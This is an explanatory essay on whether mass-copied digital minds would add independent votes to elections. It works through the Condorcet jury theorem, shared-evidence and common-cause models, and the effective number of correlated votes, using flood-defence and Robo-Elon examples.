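# Do copied minds add independent votes to an election?

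## What is the problem with copies voting?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an emulated human brain or an artificial system. Legal scholars and philosophers have asked for at least a decade what would happen to elections if such minds could vote. The difficulty is that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so one digital citizen could become a million over a weekend. Democracies give each adult citizen one vote, and none has had to deal with citizens who can be copied.

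In the draft article *Strange Intelligence*, and in an excerpt in his post *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a wealthy artificial person, Robo-Elon, who makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. The duplicates are cognitively adult from their first moment. If they are citizens, they can vote, and a million votes exceeds the winning margin in many national elections.

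Schwitzgebel considers several remedies and finds problems with each. Making duplicates wait eighteen years to vote seems excessive for minds that are already mature, while a wait of seven years, about what immigrants face before applying for citizenship, could still bring political chaos after a few election cycles. Limiting each artificial person to one duplication a year would still let the population double annually, growing 1,024-fold in ten years and turning a single founder into more than a million people in twenty. Withholding the vote altogether would leave a duplicate "not fully equal" with the original, even though it shares every trait that seemed to earn the original her rights.

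In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) had earlier described much the same puzzle, which he called the "Copy or Vote Paradox". A machine announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can discredit the claim. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 decision in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right, and claims the right to reproduce in the only way it knows, by copying itself. The copies then want to count towards representation in Congress and, eventually, to vote. Granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks which right to deny. He saw little reason to expect human-like machines in the foreseeable future, but he complained that scholars who did expect them picked out one manageable legal question and ignored the rest.

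The case is hypothetical. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an artificial system could in principle be a person even if it felt nothing, but they do not think any current system is one. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical", though he projects perhaps hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, so his figures are a poor guide to the number of persons, let alone voters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.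 Writers on copied votes assume, for argument's sake, that the copies are persons with a claim to political standing, and ask what follows.

### Copies and minds built to be loyal

A copy is a digital mind made by duplicating another. The two are identical at first but can diverge later. Schwitzgebel's main example is Shriya, an artificial person who duplicates herself. Shriya-1 keeps working as a scientist while Shriya-2 stays at home with their newborn, and over time they develop different memories, skills, habits and personalities. But if an election is held the day after the duplication, they will have the same values and weigh evidence the same way. Whatever attracts one of them to a candidate will probably attract the other. They also share mistakes, so if Shriya-1 has misread the candidate's tax plan, Shriya-2 has too.

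A pre-set loyalty is a lasting disposition, built in by a mind's maker, to support a given person, party or cause. A mind can have such a loyalty without being a copy of anyone. A party could commission a million minds from scratch, each with its own temperament and line of work, and install the same loyalty in all of them. They might disagree about nearly everything except how to vote. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about a related but more extreme design, an AI "preinstalled" with the desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators' benefit.

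Copying a voter and making minds with a pre-set loyalty can both produce a bloc, a set of voters who all vote the same way, but the blocs would hold together for different reasons. A million copies of an undecided voter might go to either party. A good argument that reached all of them could change all their votes at once, and years of separate experience could lead them to vote differently from one another. Minds with a pre-set loyalty would keep it despite such arguments and experiences, if their maker had instilled it well.

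*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that anyone can create a population of agents with identical motives by copying an AI whose goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they don't refer to the agent who has them. If an AI wants a harbour built, for example, a thousand copies of it will all want the same thing. But if a mind that wants to be rich is copied, the original and the copy will each want the money in the same bank account. (In Schwitzgebel's example of a duplicated mind, he thinks half of Shriya-1's money should probably go to Shriya-2.) So copying alone guarantees that the minds are similar at the start, but not that they share interests.

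There is also no sharp line between copying a mind and creating a new one. A maker could add random or directed variation to each duplicate, or adjust ready-made adolescent minds from a library, so Schwitzgebel treats duplication as one end of a continuum. An election law that excluded only exact duplicates would still allow a million near-duplicates who voted just as uniformly.

In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion about democracy among emulated human minds, one commenter suggests giving new copies the vote after a moderate delay, once they have diverged. The commenter compares this with parents, who may teach children their values but must wait eighteen years for them to vote. Sceptical replies object that children already tend to share their parents' politics, and that a designer of emulated minds could ensure that they never diverge. That seems right, so any waiting period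 would make copies less likely to vote as a bloc only if their maker has left them free to change.

### Change the franchise or regulate creation

Bostrom and Shulman write that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. This is one of a long list of propositions, all of which they offer very tentatively. Their reasoning is that digital minds can reproduce quickly and cheaply. A human faction that hopes to outbreed its rivals has to raise children for nearly two decades, while a digital faction needs hardware and electricity. If the voting rules stayed the same, an election could be decided by which party had paid to create more digital minds.

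In their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom describe one way to modify the franchise. They expect that if human beings could spawn exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change to stop contests from turning on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest that a creator might have to share voting power with the copies. Robo-Elon and his million duplicates would then share one vote, so he would gain no voting power by copying himself. But each duplicate would have only about a millionth of a vote, which is practically none. The rule also does little about minds built from scratch, unless the law treats their manufacturer as the creator whose single vote they all divide.

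Regulating the creation of copies limits the number of new voters without changing who has the right to vote. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits issued under a quota, or a bond that prospective parents post to cover their offspring's needs. Any such rule must also address copies made illegally, since they will exist even though the law forbade making them. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the law might limit the political power of these copies to reduce the incentive for making them. This is in tension with another principle they propose, that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. They reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. That may be true, but limiting the copy's political power would penalize it for something its maker did.

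These two options may also not be the only ones, since a society could let the result stand. Shulman and Bostrom themselves observe that democratic principles would entitle digital minds to political control if they formed an enormous supermajority, and someone who regards every copy as a full citizen might say that Robo-Elon's candidate has won. Bostrom and Shulman assume that this would be intolerable when they write "must" in their proposition. Most people would probably agree, but they could have quite different reasons.

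One complaint is that a rich person has bought an election by manufacturing the electorate. Another is that the million ballots contain hardly more thought than one ballot would. The second complaint can apply without the first. Suppose that a construction firm copied one engineer a million times to build bridges, years before any election was in view. Nobody has rigged anything, and the copies pay taxes, follow the news and vote as they think best. One may still suspect that their million votes merely repeat one engineer's opinion. A ban on mass-producing copies for political purposes would not address that suspicion.

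### Personhood, number and independence

The suspicion about the engineers is that their votes are not independent. It is easy to confuse this with the questions of whether a copy is a person and how many persons a set of copies contains.

Personhood is the most familiar of these. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, expects there to be AI systems whose personhood people can reasonably dispute. Treating them as persons risks sacrificing real human interests for entities that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing to do so risks grievously wronging them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would decide whether a system is a person by asking whether it has the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, John Rawls's "two moral powers". Either way, the question is about the properties of a single mind, and the answer could be the same if that mind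 had no copies.

Even when everyone agrees that a system contains persons, it can be hard to say how many. Shulman and Bostrom remark in a footnote that an exact copy might be a new person or might be another instance of the person it was copied from. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, "one person, one vote" presupposes persons who are fairly discrete and easy to count. They doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself at will and merge with the copies again, and they leave open how many votes it should have. A blog post, *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), imagines a being that divides, collects a benefit for each of its parts, and then recombines into one individual who has all the benefits. In an election, such a being could split before polling day, cast a vote for each part, and merge the next morning. Shiller faces a similar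 counting problem in compiling statistics. One model on one cluster of processors might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he chooses to count the friends, as users meet them, instead of the hardware.

Roughly, two votes are independent if, given which option is better, whether one voter is right does not change the probability that the other is right. The number of persons voting does not determine whether their votes are independent. Members of a congregation who all follow their pastor's voting advice are clearly separate persons, but their votes are far from independent. Two copies of Shriya who parted forty years ago, and have since lived in different countries and followed different news, might vote more independently of each other than two neighbours in that congregation. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that copies are one person because they vote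 alike, or that a million copies must make a million independent judgments because they are a million persons.

### What a vote may be

How much it matters that copies don't vote independently depends on what a vote is. Suppose a town must choose between two flood defences, a sea wall and a restored marsh. A thousand of its residents are recent copies of one woman, and all of them vote for the wall.

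A vote may be a judgment about what is best. In that case, the residents are judging which defence will serve the town better, and the point of asking many people is that they can correct one another's errors. Agreement among copies is then much weaker evidence than it seems. Schwitzgebel takes up an idea from Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulated minds. In it, a person who cannot decide on a college or a marriage creates a thousand duplicates, gives them information and time to think, and follows the conclusion that nine hundred of them reach. This may be sensible, but their agreement shows what this one person would probably have concluded after long thought. If she overlooks something about marshes, her duplicates are likely to overlook it too.

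A vote may also be a claim on behalf of the voter's own interests. If the thousand copies all live on the low ground by the harbour, in homes that could flood, they vote alike because they face the same loss. Human neighbours on the same street do this too, and nobody proposes to merge their votes. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an emulated human brain whose owners deny her any say in the arrangements that govern her life. They argue that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with capacities like hers have a significant interest in such a say. That argument is just as strong if another Emma wants the same thing. On this understanding, correlation is a worry only where it casts doubt on whose interest the vote expresses, as it might if the contractor who sells the wall had built the voters.

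Finally, a vote may be a public sign of its holder's equal status. The copy whom Schwitzgebel calls not fully equal has lost something of this kind, no matter how she would have voted. Correlation among the copies' votes therefore seems irrelevant here, although people disagree about whether equal status requires counting every copy separately.

A single ballot can fit all of these understandings at once. *Ideas wanted* opens with a list of democracy's supposed merits that mixes them, including the competition of governing ideas, the alignment of rulers' interests with those of the ruled, and the fairness of giving each person one vote. The thousand votes for the wall could be nearly worthless as a thousand opinions on flood defence and still represent a thousand homes.

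## What does the Condorcet jury theorem mean by independence?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. It was largely forgotten until Duncan Black revived it in the twentieth century, and according to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), Bernard Grofman gave it its present name. Roughly, if every voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters are independent, then the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If a million copies of one mind met those conditions, their votes would be excellent evidence of which policy was better. Whether they can meet them depends on what independence means, and later writers on the theorem have defined it in more than one way.

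### The classical theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is better regardless of how anyone votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's other premises: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one, they are independent, everyone votes for exactly one option, and the majority decides. The theorem also assumes that people vote sincerely, for the option they believe is better.

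Let $p$ be each voter's competence, the probability of picking the better option, and let $n$ be the number of voters, which is odd so that there are no ties. The probability that a majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that one particular set of $k$ voters is right and everyone else is wrong, and the binomial coefficient counts how many such sets there are. The sum runs over every $k$ large enough to be a majority. We can multiply the individual probabilities because the theorem assumes that the votes are independent.

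When each voter has a competence of 0.55, a majority of three voters is right with probability $0.55^3 + 3 \times 0.55^2 \times 0.45$, or about 57%, which is hardly better than one voter. But a majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. By the law of large numbers, the share of voters who are right gets closer to 55% as the group grows, so it becomes very unlikely to fall below half.

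Under the theorem, a large group is almost certain to choose correctly even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters, each with a 0.51 probability of being right, would choose correctly with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They regard this as a reason to distrust the theorem's premises, since it would make modern democracies practically infallible whenever they voted on two options. They think it plausible that voters are right more often than wrong on average, so they attribute the problem to the independence premise.

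### Voters who agree can still be independent

Independent voters can agree often. Suppose two independent engineers are advising a town that must choose between a sea wall and a restored marsh. Each engineer is right nine times in ten, and beforehand the two defences are equally likely to be the better one. The engineers are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. An outsider who hears that one engineer favours the wall should therefore raise her probability that the other does too from 50% to 82%.

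These engineers may nonetheless be independent in the theorem's sense. Suppose the outsider learns that the wall is better. She should then think it 90% likely that the second engineer favours the wall, whatever the first engineer said. The engineers tend to agree because they are both responding to the same fact, which she now knows. This is why the definition of independence includes the words "given which option is better".

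Dietrich and Spiekermann compare the votes to tosses of a "predictor coin", whose shape depends on the truth and favours the correct side. Early tosses can help someone predict later ones a little better by revealing something about the coin's shape, but they don't help someone who already knows the shape.

Another reason to hold the truth fixed is that one option is often easier to recognize as correct than the other, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) point out in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. Guilt may be easier to detect than innocence, for example. In that case, learning that one juror was right makes it more likely that the defendant was guilty, and therefore that the other jurors were right too. That link between the jurors also disappears once we hold the defendant's guilt or innocence fixed.

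Agreement between copies of a mind suggests dependence when it is greater than their competence explains, and especially when they are wrong together. Frequent agreement alone is not enough. A thousand independent voters who were each right nine times in ten would split about 900 to 100 and would almost never be unanimous. When the thousand copies in the flood-defence town all vote for the wall, either they are very nearly infallible or something else is making them vote alike.

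### Dependence without influence

The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that votes are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning about some of them doesn't help one to predict the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against confusing this with causal independence, which means that no vote affects another. Votes can easily be causally independent without being probabilistically independent, so a secret ballot does not guarantee the independence the theorem assumes, even if it prevents voters from following one another's votes.

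In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and prevents them from talking to each other. All the advisers read the same published figures. If the figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will be wrong. The same could happen if they all relied on one mistaken theory about credit markets, or if bad weather gave them all headaches. In each case, given that a recession is coming, learning that several advisers failed to predict it makes it more probable that something misled them all, and therefore that the next adviser failed too.

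The figures, the theory and the weather are common causes, meaning that each affects several votes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if things are correlated although none of them affects another, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, use this principle to work out when the classical form of independence can be expected. It holds if no voter's opinion causes another's and the only common cause of their opinions is the fact of which option is better. They think these conditions are quite special, and surely they are right, since voters who read the same newspaper or went to the same schools do not satisfy them.

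A common cause can remove most of the benefit of voting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that label speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three run on the same AI model, but they receive different examples or different stretches of the recording. They are right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote is right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Voting therefore gained only one percentage point over the best classifier instead of seven or eight, although the paper describes its result as consistent with weak positive correlation.

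### When everyone sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examine one common cause in detail, the evidence that jurors share. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror concludes that the person was there. Adding more jurors would not help, but it might if each one brought a new and separate piece of evidence, which is roughly what the classical theorem requires. Real jurors all consider the same testimony and exhibits, and the law usually forbids them to use anything else.

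In this model, the state of the world (guilty or not guilty) affects the votes only through the evidence. If you knew that the defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would infer that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. So the votes are not independent given the defendant's guilt, but they are independent given the evidence, because the jurors interpret it separately. One may take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, and another as a sign of guilt.

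Competence therefore needs a different definition. Dietrich and List define it as the probability that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, where the ideal observer interprets the evidence as well as possible but does not know the truth. This might be 0.95 when the evidence is clear and 0.55 when it is confusing. To keep the formula short, let it be the same number $p$ for all evidence, and let $q$ be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A majority can then be right in two ways. Either the evidence points to the truth and most jurors read it properly, or the evidence is misleading and most jurors misread it. The probability of a correct majority is

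$$q\,P_n + (1-q)(1-P_n),$$

where $P_n$ is the classical formula. As the jury grows, $P_n$ approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches $q$.

For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.55. A single juror is then right 53% of the time, a majority of 101 about 71% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 just under 80% of the time. Adding jurors removes errors in interpreting the evidence, but no jury of any size does better than 80% because the evidence itself is misleading the other 20% of the time.

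The limit applies to unanimous verdicts as well. In the classical model, a large enough unanimous jury leaves practically no doubt about guilt. In Dietrich and List's model, a unanimous "guilty" vote can at most show that the evidence points to guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time in either case, the defendant is still only 80% likely to be guilty. A court that required 95% certainty could not convict, even if ten million jurors agreed. This differs from earlier work on dependence, which dealt mainly with opinion leaders and schools of thought. In that work, a group with moderately correlated votes could usually still get close to certainty, but needed more voters to do so.

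Unlike jurors, voters can look for their own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether this could make the classical result hold, and gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. But something about the patient's physiology might spoil all the tests. The result seems even less likely to hold for political questions, because voters usually can't run experiments on them and must rely on a limited set of facts.

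### Holding the whole problem fixed

Shared evidence is only one of the common causes in the example of the economic advisers, so Dietrich and Spiekermann propose holding all of them fixed. They define the decision problem as the state of the world together with every common cause of the votes, including the public evidence, the prevailing theories, any deliberation beforehand and the weather. Their "New Independence" premise is that, given the problem, one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right. This is much easier to accept than the classical premise, because it allows any amount of correlation from common causes. It can still fail, for instance if one voter follows another's vote.

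However, the competence premise must also change, because a voter can be right more often than wrong across all problems and still be likely to get a particular one wrong. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, and every voter has a 0.99 chance of being right on them, while the other half are hard and the chance is 0.49. Each voter will be right 74% of the time on average. But a very large group will be right on nearly all the easy problems and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, so it will be right only about half the time, less often than a single voter.

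Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, explains why it is hard to defend the assumption that voters have a better than even chance of being right on every problem. Whether the circumstances of a problem are misleading depends on which option is better, which is what the voters are trying to find out. It is more reasonable to assume that people are usually right across a wide range of problems. But the evidence and other circumstances vary across those problems, which makes the votes correlated. A suitable notion of probability can justify either the premise that votes are independent or the premise that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but Dietrich finds none that justifies both.

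Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence premise with a weaker one. They assume that all voters have the same competence on a given problem, and that this competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4. The example of the advisers violates this premise, since competence is 0.49 half of the time and never 0.51. If both new premises hold, the probability of a correct majority increases with the size of the group, or in some special cases stays the same. As the group grows, this probability approaches the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that competence on it is exactly one half. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are hard, very large groups are right 80% of the time.

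In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that we should expect most problems to be easy, because a voter who was usually wrong could notice this and start reversing her opinions, which would make her usually right. This works for someone who predicts the weather and finds out the next day. The argument seems much weaker for elections, because voters rarely learn how the rejected policy would have turned out. If the town builds the wall, for example, nobody will see how well the marsh would have held back the sea.

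### The causal chain for copies

For the thousand residents copied from one woman, the causal chain runs from the world to the woman's mind, and from there to the copies' votes. Evidence about the coast appears in engineers' reports, news stories and books. Before she was copied, the woman had absorbed some of this evidence and ignored some, and had acquired her habits of reasoning and her sense of whom to trust. If she were an artificial system, most of this would have come from her training. The copies all start with all of this in common, so they can differ only through what happens between the copying and the vote.

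Copied minds are more alike than jurors are. Jurors share their evidence, but each interprets it separately, so a large jury can correct its members' misreadings. Copies also share a way of interpreting evidence, so they have the same habitual misreadings.

The copies therefore fail the classical test of independence. Suppose the marsh is better and one copy votes for the wall. That vote is strong evidence that the shared mind leans the wrong way on this question, so the next copy is much more likely to vote for the wall too. The votes would be independent if what the copies have in common gave them exactly the same chance of being right on every problem, but there is no reason to expect that of any real mind.

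The copies can, however, satisfy New Independence. Their shared mind is a common cause of their votes, so it belongs to the problem and we hold it fixed along with the public evidence. The causes that affect only one voter, which Dietrich calls private causes, can still vary. One copy may have talked to a fisherman, another may have slept badly, and a third may have read the planning report in a hurry. If these private causes are unrelated and no copy's vote affects another's, the votes are independent given the problem.

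Exact copies can satisfy New Independence without making the majority more accurate. If the copies have had no separate experiences and their thinking involves no randomness, then on a given problem either all of them are certain to be right or all of them are certain to be wrong. They satisfy New Independence trivially, because learning how one of them voted cannot change a probability that is already 0 or 1. An appendix to Dietrich and Spiekermann's paper covers cases of this kind, though it is about human voters. When competence on a problem is exactly 0 or 1, the probability of a correct majority is the same for a group of any size. So if the woman is right on 55% of questions, an electorate of a million exact copies of her is also right on 55% of them.

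Copies who have had some time apart can do a little better. Suppose the shared mind leans towards the better option on 70% of questions, and each copy follows this leaning 80% of the time and otherwise departs from it for some reason the other copies don't share. A single copy is then right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The majority of a large number of copies will almost always follow the shared leaning, so it is right 70% of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise that figure. Robin Hanson's imagined person could get this kind of benefit from her thousand duplicates, who would correct her passing mistakes but not her settled ones. Discussion among the copies would probably not help much either, because members of a group without diversity already know similar things and reason in similar ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

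*Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind, for voters who are independent once everything they have in common is held fixed. As their number grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that their shared circumstances give each of them less than an even chance of being right. In the paper's words, such cases are lost "no matter how many copies vote". The result also implies that correlation is sometimes harmless in the long run. If the shared mind never gave its copies less than an even chance on any question, and private causes kept their votes from being identical, then enough copies would still almost always get the right answer, though it would take more of them than it would independent voters. It is hard to believe that any mind is that reliable about politics.

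The revised theorem does not directly apply to a town where copies vote alongside other people, since it assumes that all voters are equally competent on each problem. But we can work out a simple case. Suppose the town has 2,001 other residents, each independent in the classical sense and right 55% of the time. Without copies, they would almost certainly choose the better defence. Now add 1,000 exact copies of a woman who is also right 55% of the time. If the copies are wrong, the better defence needs 1,501 votes from the other residents and can expect only about 1,100. If the copies are right, it needs only 501. In practice, the town chooses correctly when the copied woman does, which is 55% of the time. Adding the copies has made its decision much less reliable, even though each copy is as competent as the other residents. Real neighbours share evidence and would have been less reliable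 to begin with, so the drop would be smaller.

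## How much does each further copy add?

A million exact copies who see the same evidence contribute one independent judgment between them. Few copies would stay exact, though, and once some vote differently from the others, their votes together are worth more than one independent vote but less than a million. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate the number.

### The effective number of votes

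Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average score of $N$ votes is the share of voters who are right. A vote with competence $p$ has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Two such votes with correlation $\rho$ have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, which measures how much they tend to differ from the mean in the same direction.

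The variance of the average combines both. There are $N$ variances, one for each vote, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair of different votes. Adding them up and dividing by $N^2$ gives

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The average of $n$ independent votes has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes,

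$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0, this is $N$, and when $\rho$ is 1, it is 1. For values of $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it rises with $N$ but never passes $1/\rho$.

| Correlation | 10 votes | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | Ceiling ($1/\rho$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

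*Odds Law* gives the example of a thousand votes with a correlation of 0.1, which together are worth about ten independent votes. At that correlation, the second vote adds 0.82 of an independent vote, the eleventh adds 0.24, and the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.01. A correlation of 0.1 is fairly low. Two voters with this correlation who are each right half the time would agree on 55% of questions, compared with 50% if they were independent.

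For example, suppose 1,000 voters are each right 55% of the time. If they are independent, the share who are right has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so it will hardly ever drop below half. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 16 points, the same as for ten independent voters. The share will often drop below half, and the majority will be wrong.

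### Spread is not accuracy

We can use the effective number to predict how widely the share of correct votes will vary. To predict how often the majority will be correct, we also need to know which questions the copies get wrong together.

Suppose that 80% of questions are straightforward for a certain mind, and each of its copies gets them right with probability 0.7. The other 20% are misleading, and each copy gets them right with probability 0.3. Within each kind of question, the copies err independently. One copy is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The majority of 11 copies is right about 75% of the time, and no number of copies can do better than 80%. On straightforward questions the majority usually outvotes the copies that are wrong, but on misleading questions it usually outvotes the copies that are right, so the majority of 11 is right only 8% of the time, compared with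 30% for a single copy.

A second mind finds 80% of questions hard but none misleading. Its copies are right with probability 0.54 on the hard ones and 0.94 on the rest. As before, one copy is right 62% of the time and the correlation between two copies is about 0.11, so any number of copies of either mind is worth at most about nine effective votes. But the majority votes of the two minds' copies perform very differently.

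| Number of voters | First mind (some questions misleading) | Second mind (none misleading) | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 83% | 99% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

The first mind is better to consult if we use 11 copies, but the second is much better if we use a thousand. We could not have learned this from the effective number of votes.

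Kaniovski (2008) makes the same point in general terms in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Knowing each voter's competence and the correlation between each pair of voters is not enough to calculate the probability of every possible pattern of votes, and therefore not enough to calculate how often the majority is right. He proves one theorem in which positive correlation makes a competent jury less reliable, and another, for a different family of patterns, in which it makes no difference.

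Copies probably won't resemble the second mind. *Odds Law* uses a model in which a voter is right unless the sum of a shared disturbance and a private one is too large. Both disturbances follow a bell curve. Even a slight shared disturbance sometimes makes every voter more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 55% of the time and the shared disturbance accounts for a tenth of the total variance, the majority will be right no more than about 65% of the time, however many voters there are.

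### Polling a thousand duplicates

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy in which an employer trains one emulated mind for a job and copies it a million times. *New in Draft* takes from him a more private use of copying, which is to poll a thousand duplicates on decisions such as which stocks to buy. If nine hundred duplicates agree, the chance that the person they were copied from would reach the same conclusion is 90%, give or take about two percentage points.

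A person who thinks a matter over once gets a single verdict and cannot tell whether she would reach it again. Polling her duplicates would show her. If they split 520 to 480, her verdict depends on accidents such as which consideration occurred to her first, and she might as well toss a coin or look for new information. If they split 900 to 100, more thinking of the same kind is unlikely to change her mind.

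The poll is much weaker evidence about the stocks themselves. Suppose she has the first of the two minds described above, and 700 of her thousand duplicates favour one stock. Either the question is straightforward and the 700 are right, or it is misleading and the 300 are right. Both cases would produce the same split, so if she had no view beforehand, she should be 80% confident in the majority's stock. Asking a million duplicates would not raise her confidence. If the thousand voters had been independent and each right 70% of the time, the same split would have made her practically certain.

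Hanson's other examples make a better case for the poll. Whether she should marry someone depends partly on what she wants and would go on wanting, so a leaning that all her duplicates share may be relevant. She could still be wrong about the other person. But an election over a sea wall and a marsh is more like the choice of stocks, because what the sea does doesn't depend on what she is like.

If the copies had time to search for information separately, it would also help her to read their reasons before counting their votes. One copy may have found a fact that the other 999 missed, and that copy would be outvoted.

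### Adding copies to a human electorate

Extra copies do little good and no harm when all the voters are copies, but they can make the result much worse when there are other voters, as they did in the flood-defence town.

Writers on jury theorems usually worry about adding members who know less than the existing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a larger group can cancel out more individual errors, but this may not make up for the lower average competence. Adding copies can make the result worse even when they know more than every existing member.

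If 1,001 independent humans are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Adding identical copies of a mind that is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the humans' errors, makes the majority less accurate. Its accuracy falls to about 98% with 50 copies, 85% with 100, and 70% with 200, which is the accuracy of the copied mind by itself.

The humans' margin explains these figures. On average, about 551 humans vote for the better option and 450 for the worse one. This lead of about 100 votes has a standard deviation of about 31. When the copies are wrong, 50 of them usually fail to overturn the lead, 100 overturn it about half the time, and 200 nearly always do. In a larger electorate, a smaller percentage change in the number of copies can make them decisive. Among 100,001 such humans, the expected lead is about 10,000 votes with a standard deviation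 of about 315, so 9,000 copies would do almost no harm and 11,000 would decide nearly every election. If these humans were right only 51% of the time, their expected lead would be 2% of their number, and about 2,000 copies could overturn it.

A bloc changes the result only when the humans' margin is smaller than the bloc. It corrects the result if the humans were narrowly wrong and the copies are right, and it spoils the result if the humans were narrowly right and the copies are wrong. So a bloc makes the electorate more reliable if it corrects results more often than it spoils them. With 50 copies and 1,001 independent humans, a narrow margin is one of fewer than 50 votes. The humans are narrowly right in about 5.5% of elections and narrowly wrong in fewer than 0.1%, so the copies would have to be right about 99% of the time to make the electorate more reliable.

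Very small blocs pass this test more easily. Up to eight copies of the mind that is right 70% of the time would improve the result, though by too little to notice, and ten would make it worse. Feld and Grofman showed with counterexamples that a group may gain nothing from a new member who is more competent than the average member, or even more competent than the group's majority. A large bloc of copies acts like one such member with many votes. Whether to give the bloc fewer votes depends on the best voting weights.

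### When the humans share errors too

An electorate that is right 99.9% of the time is hard to improve, and no real electorate is that accurate, so a fair comparison should assume that human voters share errors too.

Suppose that on 75% of questions the public information is sound and each human is right with probability 0.6, while on the other 25% it is misleading and each is right with probability 0.4. One human is still right 55% of the time. The correlation between two humans' errors is only about 0.03, but the majority of 1,001 humans is now right just 75% of the time. As before, suppose we add copies whose errors are unrelated to the humans' errors.

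If the copies are right 70% of the time, a bloc of 200 lowers the majority's accuracy from 75% to about 73%, and a bloc of 300 lowers it to 70%. Both drops are far smaller than the fall from 99.9%. If the copies are right 85% of the time, 200 of them raise the majority's accuracy to 80%, and 300 raise it to 85%. A hundred copies of either kind make almost no difference, because the humans' margin is about 200 votes whether they are right or wrong. In this example, a bloc improves the result exactly when the copied mind is right more often than the human majority.

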